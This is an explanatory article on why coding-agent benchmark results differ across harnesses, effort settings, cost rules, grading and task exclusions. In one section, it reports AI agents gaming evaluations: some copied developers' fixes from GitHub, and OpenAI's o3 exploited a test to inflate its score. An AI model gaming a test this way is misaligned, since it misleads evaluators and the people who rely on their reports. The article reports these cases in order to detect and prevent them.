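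Most harness comparisons run each combination of model and harness once, so they can't separate the harness's effect from run-to-run variation. Liu and Han therefore also reran unchanged combinations. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and the open-source product OpenCode on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The results below cover four of the models, and each number is the count of tasks solved in one run.

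| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 20, 18 | 18, 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |

In the median case, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of these tasks, the same share as repeating a run with an identical setup. On 445 easier tasks, scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

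Some pairings of model and harness showed larger effects. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher on the hard tasks in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. But on the easier tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. Many of its replies had reached the output cap, and OpenCode doesn't ask the model to continue a reply that is cut off. Testing only one of these models would have given a misleading impression of OpenCode in general.

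*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of SWE-bench Pro, includes a similar study of three open-weight models in three harnesses. Over 642 tasks, the choice of model explained 2.65% of the variance in outcomes, the harness 0.29% and particular pairings of the two 0.36%. Because variance is in squared units, the typical difference between models was about three times as large as that between harnesses. Task difficulty explained 31.7%. Each combination had only one trial per task, so the remaining 65% can't be separated into run-to-run variation and differences in which tasks each model is good at.

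### When the harness matters more

Other researchers have found much larger harness effects. *How good is your harness?* analyzes Terminal-Bench 2.0 and reports that picking the best harness gains about as much as picking the best model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among similarly capable models.

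Resource limits explain at least part of this disagreement. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had short time limits, and when Buchanan and colleagues extended the limits on its successor, most of GPT-5.4's 20-point advantage in Codex over Terminus-2 disappeared. *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, which found that the harness mattered little, allowed models a million tokens of context and set no limit on turns or thinking, though it did impose a 50-minute deadline.

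Context can also be the limiting resource. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of one harness on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with a context window of only 20,480 tokens and 480 seconds per trial. The control version kept the whole conversation and stopped when the window was full. The other began shortening old command output once the conversation filled half the window. It left the four newest outputs complete and cut the middle out of older ones, removing more text as they aged. In one Django trial, it reduced an output of 26,684 characters to 512.

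Complete solutions rose from 43 to 72, or from 25% to 43% of the tasks. Better context management probably accounts for much of this, but the new version also told the model to change its approach after repeated failures and corrected some badly formed commands. Lewis tested these changes only together, so the contribution of each is unknown. With a context window of 262,144 tokens, the two versions solved similar numbers of tasks. Current frontier models have windows at least that large, so they are unlikely to gain 17 points unless the tasks are long enough to fill the window.

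A poor adapter, the code that connects a harness to a benchmark, can also look like a harness effect. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. That 54-point difference is larger than the 27.4 points between the best and worst of the five harnesses in the same study.

### Large differences in cost

Harnesses affect cost more consistently than they affect scores. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka describe HarnessTax, a 2026 study by Pan, Yang and colleagues that paired seven models with three harnesses, Claude Code, Codex and pi. Each pairing made three attempts at each of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 30 from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The harness changed the cost far more than the success rate. However, the best pairing solved 97.8% of its SWE-bench Lite trials, which left little room to separate the strongest agents. Thirty tasks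 are also too few to rule out a difference of several points in success rate.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found the same pattern with two models on 50 terminal tasks. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 points across three harnesses, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of 40. One reason is that a harness resends its instructions and tool descriptions with every request. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that this fixed text is 12 to 15 times as long in Claude Code as in pi, and that Claude Code also takes 2 to 7 times as many turns. Each success cost 5 to 30 times as much with Claude Code, though success rates were similar.

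The difference in cost between harnesses depends on the model and on the provider's cache, which makes repeated text cheaper. Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest on some models, but three to four times as much on another. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that one job on the same model cost $0.08 in pi and $1.86 in Claude Code, mainly because the provider's cache hardly worked for Claude Code's requests. A cost comparison between two models in different harnesses may therefore reflect caching more than the models.

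### A common harness or each model's own?

With a common harness, both models have the same tools and instructions, so fewer other things can explain a gap between their scores. An open-source harness such as mini-SWE-agent also lets outsiders inspect and repeat the test. Company harnesses are harder to keep fixed because popular ones have more than two releases a day, according to research that Liu and Han cite. In the same research, 35 consecutive releases of one harness nearly doubled token use with no significant gain in score. Epoch AI notes that every current entry on the DeepSWE leaderboard uses mini-SWE-agent, which makes those entries easier to compare than a mixture of company results.

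One reason to test each model in its own harness is that customers use Claude in Claude Code and GPT models in Codex. Models may also depend on the tools they used during training. Liu and Han mention an experiment in which models fine-tuned on recordings from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while models without that training changed far less. A common harness could put such a model at a disadvantage that its users would never encounter.

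For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI uses its own simple harness, which offers both a text editor in Anthropic's format and a patch tool in OpenAI's. It also publishes separate results for Claude Code and Codex. Having both kinds of result is the most informative, because if a model leads both in a common harness and when each model runs in its own company's product, the lead is unlikely to come from the harness.

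### Why Claude Opus 4.8 has two scores

Claude Opus 4.8 shows how much a common harness can affect one model. At release, it scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, behind GPT-5.5 at 78.2%, according to longform.social. Anthropic's later system card for Fable 5 lists Opus 4.8 at 82.7%, after the company switched from Terminus-2 to mini-SWE-agent because Terminus-2 caused more timeouts. GPT-5.5 gained less from mini-SWE-agent, reaching 81% or 83% depending on who ran it, so its 3.6-point lead over Opus 4.8 became either a 1.7-point deficit or a 0.3-point lead.

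The new harness is the most likely cause of most of Opus 4.8's 8.1-point rise. The later score is from a high-effort run, and a change in effort level may also have contributed.

Opus 4.8 also has two scores on Frontier-Bench v0.1, 18.7% and 21.1%, but the cause of this smaller gap is less certain. Vellum lists 18.7% among the figures from the launch of Opus 5, along with 43.3% for Opus 5 and 33.7% for Fable 5. The Opus 5 system card gives a different score for Opus 5, 44.4%. Anthropic says in a footnote to the launch announcement that its effort plot for the benchmark comes from an internal run, which suggests that the main figures came from a different run.

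The scores in both pairs could differ simply because they came from separate runs. Opus 4.8's two scores are 2.4 points apart, which is about nine of the 370 trials in a run of 74 tasks with five trials each. If its results vary as much from run to run as Opus 5.5's do on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 2.1 points. Chance alone could therefore explain the gap, although a difference in effort or harness could also have produced it.

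### Tasks that evaluators leave out

Some benchmark tasks fail for reasons unrelated to the agent, for instance when a test needs a website that the container can't reach. Developers have often dropped such tasks. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and that Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Epoch AI uses 484, and Anthropic has scored later releases on all 500.

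The possible effect is easy to bound. If an evaluator drops a share *f* of the tasks and the agent scores *S* on the rest, its score on the full set must lie between

(1 − *f*) × *S* and (1 − *f*) × *S* + *f*

An agent that scores 75% on 477 tasks would score 71.6% on the full 500 if it failed all 23 missing tasks, and 76.2% if it solved them all. Leaving out those tasks could thus have raised its score by at most 3.4 points or lowered it by at most 1.2. Epoch AI's 16 missing tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points, if an agent solved every other task and none of the 16.

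The real effect is probably much smaller. At least one agent had solved 11 of those 16 tasks in public runs by the SWE-bench team, so most of them are solvable. Epoch AI checked one model, and its score changed by only 0.1 points. Exclusions could still change which of two models ranks higher if their scores are less than a point apart.

On other benchmarks, evaluators leave out a larger share of the tasks. ProgramBench asks agents to rebuild a program from its compiled version and its documentation. Anthropic dropped 34 of the 200 tasks (17%) because the original program itself scored below 90% on the hidden tests. Excluding them is sensible, but a score on the remaining 166 tasks is not comparable with one on all 200.

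Evaluators also sometimes remove individual tests from a task. On SWE-bench Multimodal, which adds images to the issues, Anthropic ignores a few tests that fail at random on its servers, including 7 of the 206 existing tests for one task. An otherwise correct patch that breaks something only those seven tests check would pass in Anthropic's version and fail in the original.

### Refusals and stand-in models

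The safety filter that hands some of Fable 5's work to Opus 4.8 is a set of classifiers, programs designed to detect dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. They can also flag harmless benchmark tasks that involve security.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, classifiers interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, about 93 of 445, and Opus 4.8 took over. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, while Mythos 5, which has the same weights, scored 88.0%. If Fable 5 would have matched Mythos 5 without the classifiers, they lowered its success rate in the interrupted trials by about 18 points. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 83.4%, so Anthropic's lead was 0.9 points with Fable 5, the model most customers could use, and 4.6 points with Mythos 5.

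The classifiers made little difference on ordinary bug fixes. Fable 5 was 0.5 points behind Mythos 5 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.3 points behind on SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic gives no ProgramBench score for Fable 5, however, because the classifiers block the benchmark's central task of reconstructing a compiled program.

An outside evaluator can separate the two parts of such a score by grading interrupted tasks separately. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* does this for Agents' Last Exam, another agent benchmark. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8%, and 17.6% of those that went to Opus 4.8. Overall, it scored 22.0% to GPT-5.5's 24.0%. These figures imply that Opus 4.8 took over on about 15% of the tasks, and that these handoffs roughly doubled GPT-5.5's lead, from 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points.

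Evaluators also score interrupted trials differently. Counting them as failures lowered Vals AI's result for Fable 5.1 by 6 points. In its own tests of Fable 5.1, Anthropic gave interrupted tasks a zero on OSWorld, a test of computer use, but on other benchmarks it let older models complete the interrupted tasks.

The share of interrupted trials alone can be misleading. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in teams on ProgramBench, a stand-in wrote at least one turn in 72% of trials, but it wrote less than 1% of all turns. On Terminal-Bench, the stand-in took over for the rest of the trial, so it may have had a larger effect even though it affected a much smaller share of trials.

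Different classifiers can widen a gap between two models from the same company. Anthropic expected the classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. In its effort sweep on Frontier-Bench, Opus 4.8 stood in for both models when classifiers intervened, although it is far weaker on that benchmark. If Opus 4.8 had completed 20.9% of Fable 5's trials there too, with its usual success rate of 18.7%, Fable 5 would have scored about 37.7% on the trials it completed itself, compared with 33.7% overall. The use of Opus 4.8 would then account for roughly 4 of the 9.6 points between Fable 5 and Opus 5.

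### Agents that look up answers

When evaluators catch an agent cheating, they can give that trial zero, as FrontierCode 1.1 does, or remove the task for all agents, as Snorkel AI did with five Senior SWE-Bench tasks. Evaluators can also prevent cheating.

The first two rules can produce different rankings. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and models A and B each solve 33 of the same 95 honestly. On the other five, A looks up every answer, while B solves two honestly.

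| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No check for cheating | 38.0% | 35.0% |
| Zero for trials with cheating | 33.0% | 35.0% |
| Remove the five tasks | 34.7% | 34.7% |

Removing the tasks takes away A's unfair gain, but it also takes away B's credit for two real solutions. The zero rule ranks the models correctly as long as the evaluator catches every case. If one model's searches are harder to detect, the rule favors that model.

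Preventing access avoids both problems. In early runs with web access, Liu and Han found that 71% of trials by DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the developers' fix from GitHub. They discarded those runs and cut off the network. Epoch AI also cuts off the network on SWE-bench Verified, and deletes the repository's history from after the issue. Without a network, agents can't read online documentation, and some software stops working. OpenCode, for example, downloads part of its search tool on first use, so Liu and Han had to install it in advance.

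Agents can also cheat without the internet by exploiting the test itself. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found that OpenAI's o3 did this in 7 of 164 attempts on one set of tasks, in an evaluation cited by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka. Counting those attempts as legitimate would have put o3's score well above that of human experts. When a benchmark's scores have no upper limit, a few extreme results can greatly change the average.

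### Errors by the grader

Two benchmarks can also disagree because one grader makes more mistakes. Datacurve had an AI judge review trials from two benchmarks. The judge disagreed with SWE-bench Pro's grader on 32% of trials and with DeepSWE's on 1.4%.

Datacurve makes DeepSWE, so it has an interest in this result, and an AI judge can be wrong too. The difference is still worth taking seriously, because OpenAI, which has no stake in DeepSWE, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. SWE-bench Pro also uses tests from existing projects, which may require details of the original fix, as happened in SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI says DeepSWE's graders are instead written by hand to check what the program does, not how it is written.

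Grading errors usually make a gap look smaller. If a grader rejects a share *a* of correct solutions and accepts a share *b* of wrong ones, and treats both models alike, then

measured gap = true gap × (1 − *a* − *b*)

If the AI judge were always right and both kinds of error were equally common, *a* and *b* would each be 0.32 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.014 on DeepSWE. A true gap of 10 points would then appear as 3.6 points on SWE-bench Pro and 9.7 on DeepSWE. The actual mix of errors may differ, so these figures only illustrate how strong the effect could be.

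Errors that favor one model, such as a model that has memorized the original fix, can instead widen or reverse a gap. More trials make such an error more consistent but don't remove it, so the tasks need to be repaired. For the 51 tasks in its Hard set, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* checks that the reference solution passes, that an empty patch fails and that at least one agent has succeeded. Reviewers also edited the instructions for 39 of those tasks. These checks rule out impossible tasks, but a test that meets all of them could still reject some correct solutions.

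## At which settings should two models be compared?

An evaluator who has chosen the harness, tasks, grader and budget still has to choose a reasoning-effort level for each model. That choice alone can determine which model scores higher, even if the scores have no statistical error.

### Seven rules applied to two models

Suppose two models, A and B, have the true success rates in this table. At every level, A costs twice as much per task as B but takes half as long.

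| Effort | A's score | B's score | A's cost | B's cost | A's time | B's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 44% | 42% | $1 | $0.50 | 5 min | 10 min |
| medium | 50% | 49% | $2 | $1 | 10 min | 20 min |
| high | 56% | 54% | $4 | $2 | 20 min | 40 min |
| xhigh | 60% | 58% | $8 | $4 | 40 min | 80 min |
| max | 63% | 57% | $16 | $8 | 80 min | 160 min |

Model A's default reasoning effort is medium and model B's is high. Evaluators commonly match two such models in one of seven ways, each suited to a different question.

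| Rule | Question | Settings here | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | What do users get if they change nothing? | A medium, B high | B, 54 to 50 |
| Same label | What do users get if they pick the same word for both? | Both high | A, 56 to 54 |
| Maximum effort | What can each model do at its top setting? | Both max | A, 63 to 57 |
| Best level | What can each model do at its most successful setting? | A max, B xhigh | A, 63 to 58 |
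| Equal cost | What does $4 per task buy? | A high, B xhigh | B, 58 to 56 |
| Equal time | What can each model do in 40 minutes per task? | A xhigh, B high | A, 60 to 54 |
| Whole curve | How does the answer change with the sum spent? | All | B below $6 per task, A above |

Every row is correct, so "A is better than B" means little unless the reader knows which rule was used to compare them. Some rules are less reliable than others because their results depend on labels, prices or luck.

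### Default settings and equal labels

A test at default settings shows what people get if they never change the effort level, as many users probably don't. The default is also easy to document because, according to Anthropic, requesting a Claude model's default level has the same effect as leaving the effort field out, so an evaluator can record the level without changing the test.

A model's default reasoning effort reflects its company's decision about how to balance cost and quality. Claude Fable 5.2 defaults to high and Opus 5.5 to medium, so a test at their defaults can't separate the difference between the models from the effect of their effort settings. A company could also raise its default to move up a leaderboard that tests models at their defaults, and its customers would pay for the extra tokens.

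Using the same reasoning-effort label works well for comparing two harnesses that run one model, because the model gets the same instruction in both. Different models, even from the same company, can do different amounts of work under the same label. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, lists the cost of having several OpenAI models draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Dividing each cost by the model's output price gives a rough token count.

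| Effort | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| high | 18.4¢, about 3,700 tokens | 11.6¢, about 2,900 tokens |
| xhigh | 33.9¢, about 6,800 tokens | 17.7¢, about 4,400 tokens |
| max | 63.2¢, about 12,600 tokens | 88.7¢, about 22,200 tokens |

When producing drawings, GPT-6.2 Astra wrote fewer tokens than its predecessor at high effort and many more at max. This is a small sample, with one drawing per setting, and the pattern may not carry over to coding. If it does, comparing both models at high would give the older model more tokens, while comparing both at max would give the newer one more.

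Some evaluators translate the labels into token budgets, but this can be just as uneven. HAL, a group of agent leaderboards at Princeton University, includes *CORE-Bench Hard*, on which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code. For reasoning models from companies other than OpenAI, HAL set low to 1,024 thinking tokens, medium to 2,048 and high to 4,096. OpenAI's models ran at OpenAI's own levels, so one model could do far more thinking than another even when both were set to "high".

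On that leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's better result at high effort is 37.8% and o4-mini's is 35.6%, a difference of one task in 45. This doesn't show how Sonnet would have done with a larger budget. HAL's budget made no visible difference for Claude Opus 4.5. The model's two entries at high effort scored 42.2% and 31.1%, and two comparable entries with no stated effort level scored 42.2% and 33.3%.

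### Maximum effort and the best level

Running every model at its highest effort level is a sensible way to estimate the most it can do, which a safety assessment needs. Anthropic recommends max effort on Fable 5.2 mainly for testing the limits of its capability, and otherwise only for rare tasks that justify any expense or delay. For other work, it suggests starting at high, which already gives most of the gain in capability. A ranking at max therefore compares models at a setting that most customers have little reason to use.

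The top reasoning effort levels also differ between companies. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, has no level above high. And a model can score worse at its highest level than at a lower one, as Opus 5 did on FrontierCode.

Reporting each model's best level avoids penalizing a model for that kind of decline. It shows the result a careful user would get by trying every level and keeping the one that works best. However, the best level depends on the tasks, so a user with different work would have to repeat the search. The best level is also easy to misreport. Two days after publishing its system card for Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the model's best level on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, from max to high.

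### How luck inflates the best of several levels

The highest of several measured scores is usually inflated by luck. Suppose a model is equally good at all five effort levels, and an evaluator runs 100 tasks five times at each level. With the same mix of tasks as in the earlier 66-task example, each level's score has a run-to-run standard error of 1.3 points. The five scores will scatter around the same true value, and the evaluator will publish the highest, which will usually be above that value.

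The average excess of the highest score over the true value is

excess = *c* × standard error

where *c* depends on the number of levels and comes from the bell curve.

| Levels measured | *c* | Excess with five trials per task | Excess with one trial per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

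A model with five equally good levels would thus beat an equally good model with a single level by 1.5 points on average. The advantage would disappear if the model were rerun at its winning level. Against a model with three levels, the advantage would be about 0.4 points.

Even when two models have five levels each, the best-level rule slightly favors the one whose effort setting makes less difference. If one level is far better than the rest, it scores highest regardless of luck, and the excess is close to zero. If all five levels perform about equally, the excess is nearly the full 1.5 points.

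This bias is larger than some published gaps. In its launch report for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states that its scores are "the maximum at any effort." On FrontierCode 1.1's Main set, it lists Astra at 53.3%, Opus 5 at 53.4% and Fable 5 at 53.5%. These scores are so close that their order gives almost no information. OpenAI also gave Astra a message, similar to part of its instructions in Codex, that told it to avoid unrelated cleanup and follow the repository's conventions. OpenAI says it did not optimize the message for the benchmark, but Anthropic had found that a comparable instruction helped Opus 5 and did not use it for the official score.

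The remedy is to choose the level with one set of trials and report the score from another. With five trials per level, an evaluator could use two to choose and three to report, but reporting from three trials instead of five raises the standard error from 1.3 to 1.7 points. Rotating the trials makes better use of them. The evaluator picks the best level using four trials, records that level's score in the fifth, repeats this with each trial left out in turn, and averages the five results. Every trial then contributes to the reported score, but no trial helps choose the level it is used to score.

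Separate trials remove only the advantage a level gets from lucky runs. A level may also happen to suit these 100 tasks, and rerunning them would not remove that advantage. To estimate performance on new work, the evaluator can choose the level on half of the tasks, score it on the other half, and then swap the halves. The evaluator can also avoid selecting a level from the results by naming it before the test or publishing the score at every level.

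### Equal cost, equal tokens and equal time

It is natural for buyers who pay by the token to compare models at equal cost. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that on CursorBench 3.2, a benchmark from the code editor company Cursor, Opus 5 scores 70% at $8.23 per task and Fable 5 scores 70.5% at $17.32. The scores are nearly equal, but the cost of 100 tasks with Fable 5 would cover about 210 with Opus 5. At those success rates, Fable 5 would solve about 70 tasks and Opus 5 about 147.

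That calculation gives a cost per solved task of $24.57 against $11.76. This figure is useful when both models can do the work, but it is a poor basis for ranking models in general, because a model can rank high by solving only the easy tasks cheaply. In the invented example, B at low effort has the lowest cost per solved task, $1.19, but also the lowest score, so it would be of no use to a buyer with hard tasks.

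To compare two models at equal cost, an evaluator can pick the reasoning effort levels whose average costs are closest. If one model averages $3 per task and the other has levels averaging $2 and $4, the evaluator can run the second model on a random half of the tasks at each level, for an average of $3. Capping each task at $3 is stricter, because it turns every success that would have cost more into a failure.

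A comparison at equal token counts doesn't depend on prices, but one token from a large model takes more computing power than one from a small model. It also requires evaluators to measure the tokens each model used rather than the budget it received. When ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* compared models on visual puzzles in 2025, Gemini treated thinking budgets "as very loose guidelines," while Claude followed them more closely.

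A ratio of token counts isn't enough to compare two models either. On the original FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 used up to four times fewer tokens than Opus 4.8, and conclude that it offered the better balance of cost and intelligence. But Opus 4.8 scored about twice as high on the hardest tasks. Comparing the two at equal token counts would require Opus 4.8's score at a lower effort level, where it might still have led. On OWE-Bench, by contrast, Fable 5.2 finished with the higher score, but GPT-6 Astra led at every token count its own runs reached.

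Comparing models at equal time matters most to people who wait for the result or have a deadline. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at roughly 75 minutes. Astra scored higher in less time, and limiting Sol to 40 minutes would be unlikely to raise its score. Most comparisons are less clear, and they can change when a provider speeds up its servers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the new models generate output up to 30% faster than their predecessors.

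### The whole cost-score curve

A cost-score curve plots a model's score against its cost per task at each effort level. If the effort labels and defaults are marked, readers can use the curve to apply every rule except equal time, which needs a second plot. ARC Prize argued in 2025 that results should always include both score and cost, because developers can increase accuracy by spending more. On its first set of puzzles, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored about 15 points higher than the released version but cost 400 times as much per task (75.7% at $200, compared with 60.8% at $0.50).

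The most useful points lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option beats on both score and cost. In the invented example, B's points from low to xhigh are on the frontier, and the frontier's two most expensive points are A's. Between $4 and $8 per task, a user can mix A's high and xhigh levels and gain one point for each extra dollar. B stays at 58%, so the curves cross at $6. If each score has a run-to-run standard error of 1.3 points, the standard error of the gap between the models is about 1.8 points. An error of that size would move the crossing to $4.20 or $7.80, so published curves need error bars as much as single scores do.

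Real curves also cross. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model scores 65 on the benchmarking firm's Intelligence Index, the highest of any model, at $26.54 and 44 minutes per task. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) finds that OpenAI's models occupy most of the cost frontier, and that the rest are from Anthropic and Meta. GPT-6.2 Sol, for example, matches GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of its cost. Fable 5.2 therefore suits someone who wants the highest score at any price, while an OpenAI model is better value at most smaller budgets. The index covers much more than coding, so this division may not hold for coding alone.

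A curve can also show progress that isn't visible in a score at max effort. On the firm's Coding Agent Index at max, GPT-6.2 Astra tied with GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol was 3 points below GPT-6.1 Sol. But several effort levels of both new models are on the index's cost frontier.

The lower levels are cheap to run, which weakens the main objection to publishing curves, the expense of running every level. In the invented example, one trial of A at all five levels costs $31 per task, about twice as much as max alone. An evaluator with less money could test three levels.

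Part of a curve is sometimes enough to compare two models. Anthropic needed only Fable 5's medium-effort score to show that the model led FrontierCode, because the rivals' scores came from their best effort levels. The rivals could still have compared favorably, but only on cost or time.

### Why cost is a shifting yardstick

Suppose A's developer halves its prices. A would then cost the same as B at every label and lead at every cost up to $8, although neither model had changed. Such cuts are common. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, the model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than Fable 5.1. GPT-6.2 Astra's prices are also 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's.

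The price of cached text can matter more for an agent, because the agent re-reads the whole conversation at every step. This table shows the cost of one hypothetical trial in which the agent re-reads 10 million cached tokens, reads 200,000 new ones and writes 100,000. It excludes any charge for storing text in the cache.

| Price list | Cached input | New input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
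| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $2.00 | $5.00 | $17.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $4.00 | $1.60 | $4.00 | $9.60 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $2.00 | $1.60 | $4.00 | $7.60 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's basic prices are 20% lower than its predecessor's, but this trial costs 44% less because the cached price fell from $1.00 to $0.40 per million tokens. Fable 5.2 has the same basic prices as GPT-6.2 Astra, but the trial costs 21% less with it. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut its cached price by 75% with Fable 5.1 without changing its basic prices.

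Evaluators who ignore caching can overstate an agent's cost several times over. *CORE-Bench Hard* calculates costs without it, and by that method the GPT-6.2 Astra trial would cost $85.60 instead of $9.60. The error is largest for agents that take many small steps, so it can change which of two agents appears cheaper. Fable 5.2's run on the Intelligence Index used 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens. The output cost about $11,000 at list price. The input would have cost about $226,000 with no caching and $5,700 if every token had come from the cache.

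Different tokenizers also make prices per token harder to compare. If a new model's tokenizer splits the same file into 20% more tokens, reading the file costs 20% more at the same price per token.

Fast modes save time but cost more. Fable 5.2's fast mode generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price, and GPT-6 Astra's is up to twice as fast for twice the price. Using a fast mode should therefore help a model when models are compared at equal time and hurt it when they are compared at equal cost.

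Many developers pay a monthly subscription instead of a price per token, so they are limited by how much work the plan allows. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Sol completes more tasks than GPT-6.1 Sol on the same plan. Developers can't work out the size of that difference from prices per token.

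If evaluators publish separate counts of new input, cached input and output tokens, readers can recalculate costs at current prices, which corrects for most of these changes. HAL's leaderboard partly supports this with a form where readers can enter other token prices and recalculate every cost.

### Which rules publishers use

Maximum effort and the best level are the most common bases for headline scores.

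| Publisher | Effort behind the main scores | Cost or time reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5.2 page | Highest available level unless marked | None in the benchmark table |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra launch | Highest score at any level | Time on OSWorld 2.0 |
| Lu and colleagues, original FrontierCode | Best level, after five trials per task at each | A remark on token use |
| Epoch AI, on FrontierSWE v2 | Maximum | Average cost and time per task |
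| Artificial Analysis | Top level, with other levels on cost plots | Cost, tokens and time per task |
| CAIS, SWE-bench Pro | xhigh for GPT-5.4 models, not stated for Claude | None, but a limit of 100 minutes per task |
| *CORE-Bench Hard*, from HAL | OpenAI's own levels, and fixed thinking budgets for other reasoning models | Total cost without caching |

A single table can mix settings chosen by different rules. In Anthropic's row for FrontierCode 2.0, the two Fable models ran at xhigh and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are unmarked, which according to Anthropic's footnote means they ran at their highest level, max. This mixture would be expected if the scores came from each model's best level. The leaderboard in Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) also mixes high, xhigh and max, and gives no level for the winner, Fable 5. Its 20-point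 lead is probably too large to be explained by differences in effort level. The next four models are within 4.5 points of one another, and each has a margin of error of more than 6 points, so their order is not reliable.

OpenAI's more recent announcements put more weight on cost. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasizes better results with fewer output tokens. According to Newsroom America's summary of the launch, Sol came within 0.5 points of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost, and Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost. These claims are more informative than scores alone, but each compares only one setting per model. If Fable 5.2 scores nearly as well on that exam at a lower effort level, Astra's true cost advantage is much smaller than twentyfold.

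Companies' tables also include rivals' scores from several sources. In the GPT-6 Astra report, Claude's results on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, reflect three changes to the test that Anthropic describes in its system card. The Claude scores on OSWorld 2.0 come from the benchmark's official leaderboard, and OpenAI ran the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional, a medical test. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 table lists GPT-6 Astra at 41.4% on AutomationBench and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, the same figures OpenAI published. On Terminal-Bench-Science, it lists Astra at 68.1%, while OpenAI reported 64.6% in its launch report.

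A company that copies a rival's published score saves the expense of running the rival's model and avoids the suspicion that it ran the model badly. But the copied score depends on the rival's harness, effort level and selection rule. CAIS's results for SWE-bench Pro show how much this can matter. OpenAI reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4, 4.3 points above the 53.4% that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.6. When CAIS ran both models in Terminus-2, Opus 4.6 led by 56.7% to 50.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% in OpenAI's harness, which was still below Opus 4.6. CAIS gives no effort level for Opus 4.6, so readers can't tell whether effort contributed to the reversal.

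### The minimum a report should disclose

Vals AI lists the provider, effort level, output cap and sampling settings on its model pages, which is a good start. For others to compare a score with their own, the evaluator needs to publish at least:

- the exact model, the date of the run, and the effort level it used, even if that was the default
- every effort level tested, the score at each, and how the evaluator chose the one in the headline
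- the harness and its version, along with any instructions added for the benchmark
- the limits on time, tokens, reply length, turns and money, plus the hardware and network access
- the version of the task set, the tasks left out, and the treatment of refusals, stand-in models and cheating
- the number of trials, the result of each trial on each task, and whether the margin of error covers only reruns or also new tasks
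- new input, cached input and output tokens per task, with the prices and their date
- the average time per task, and whether the model ran in a fast mode
- the source of every score the evaluator didn't measure, with the effort level and harness behind it
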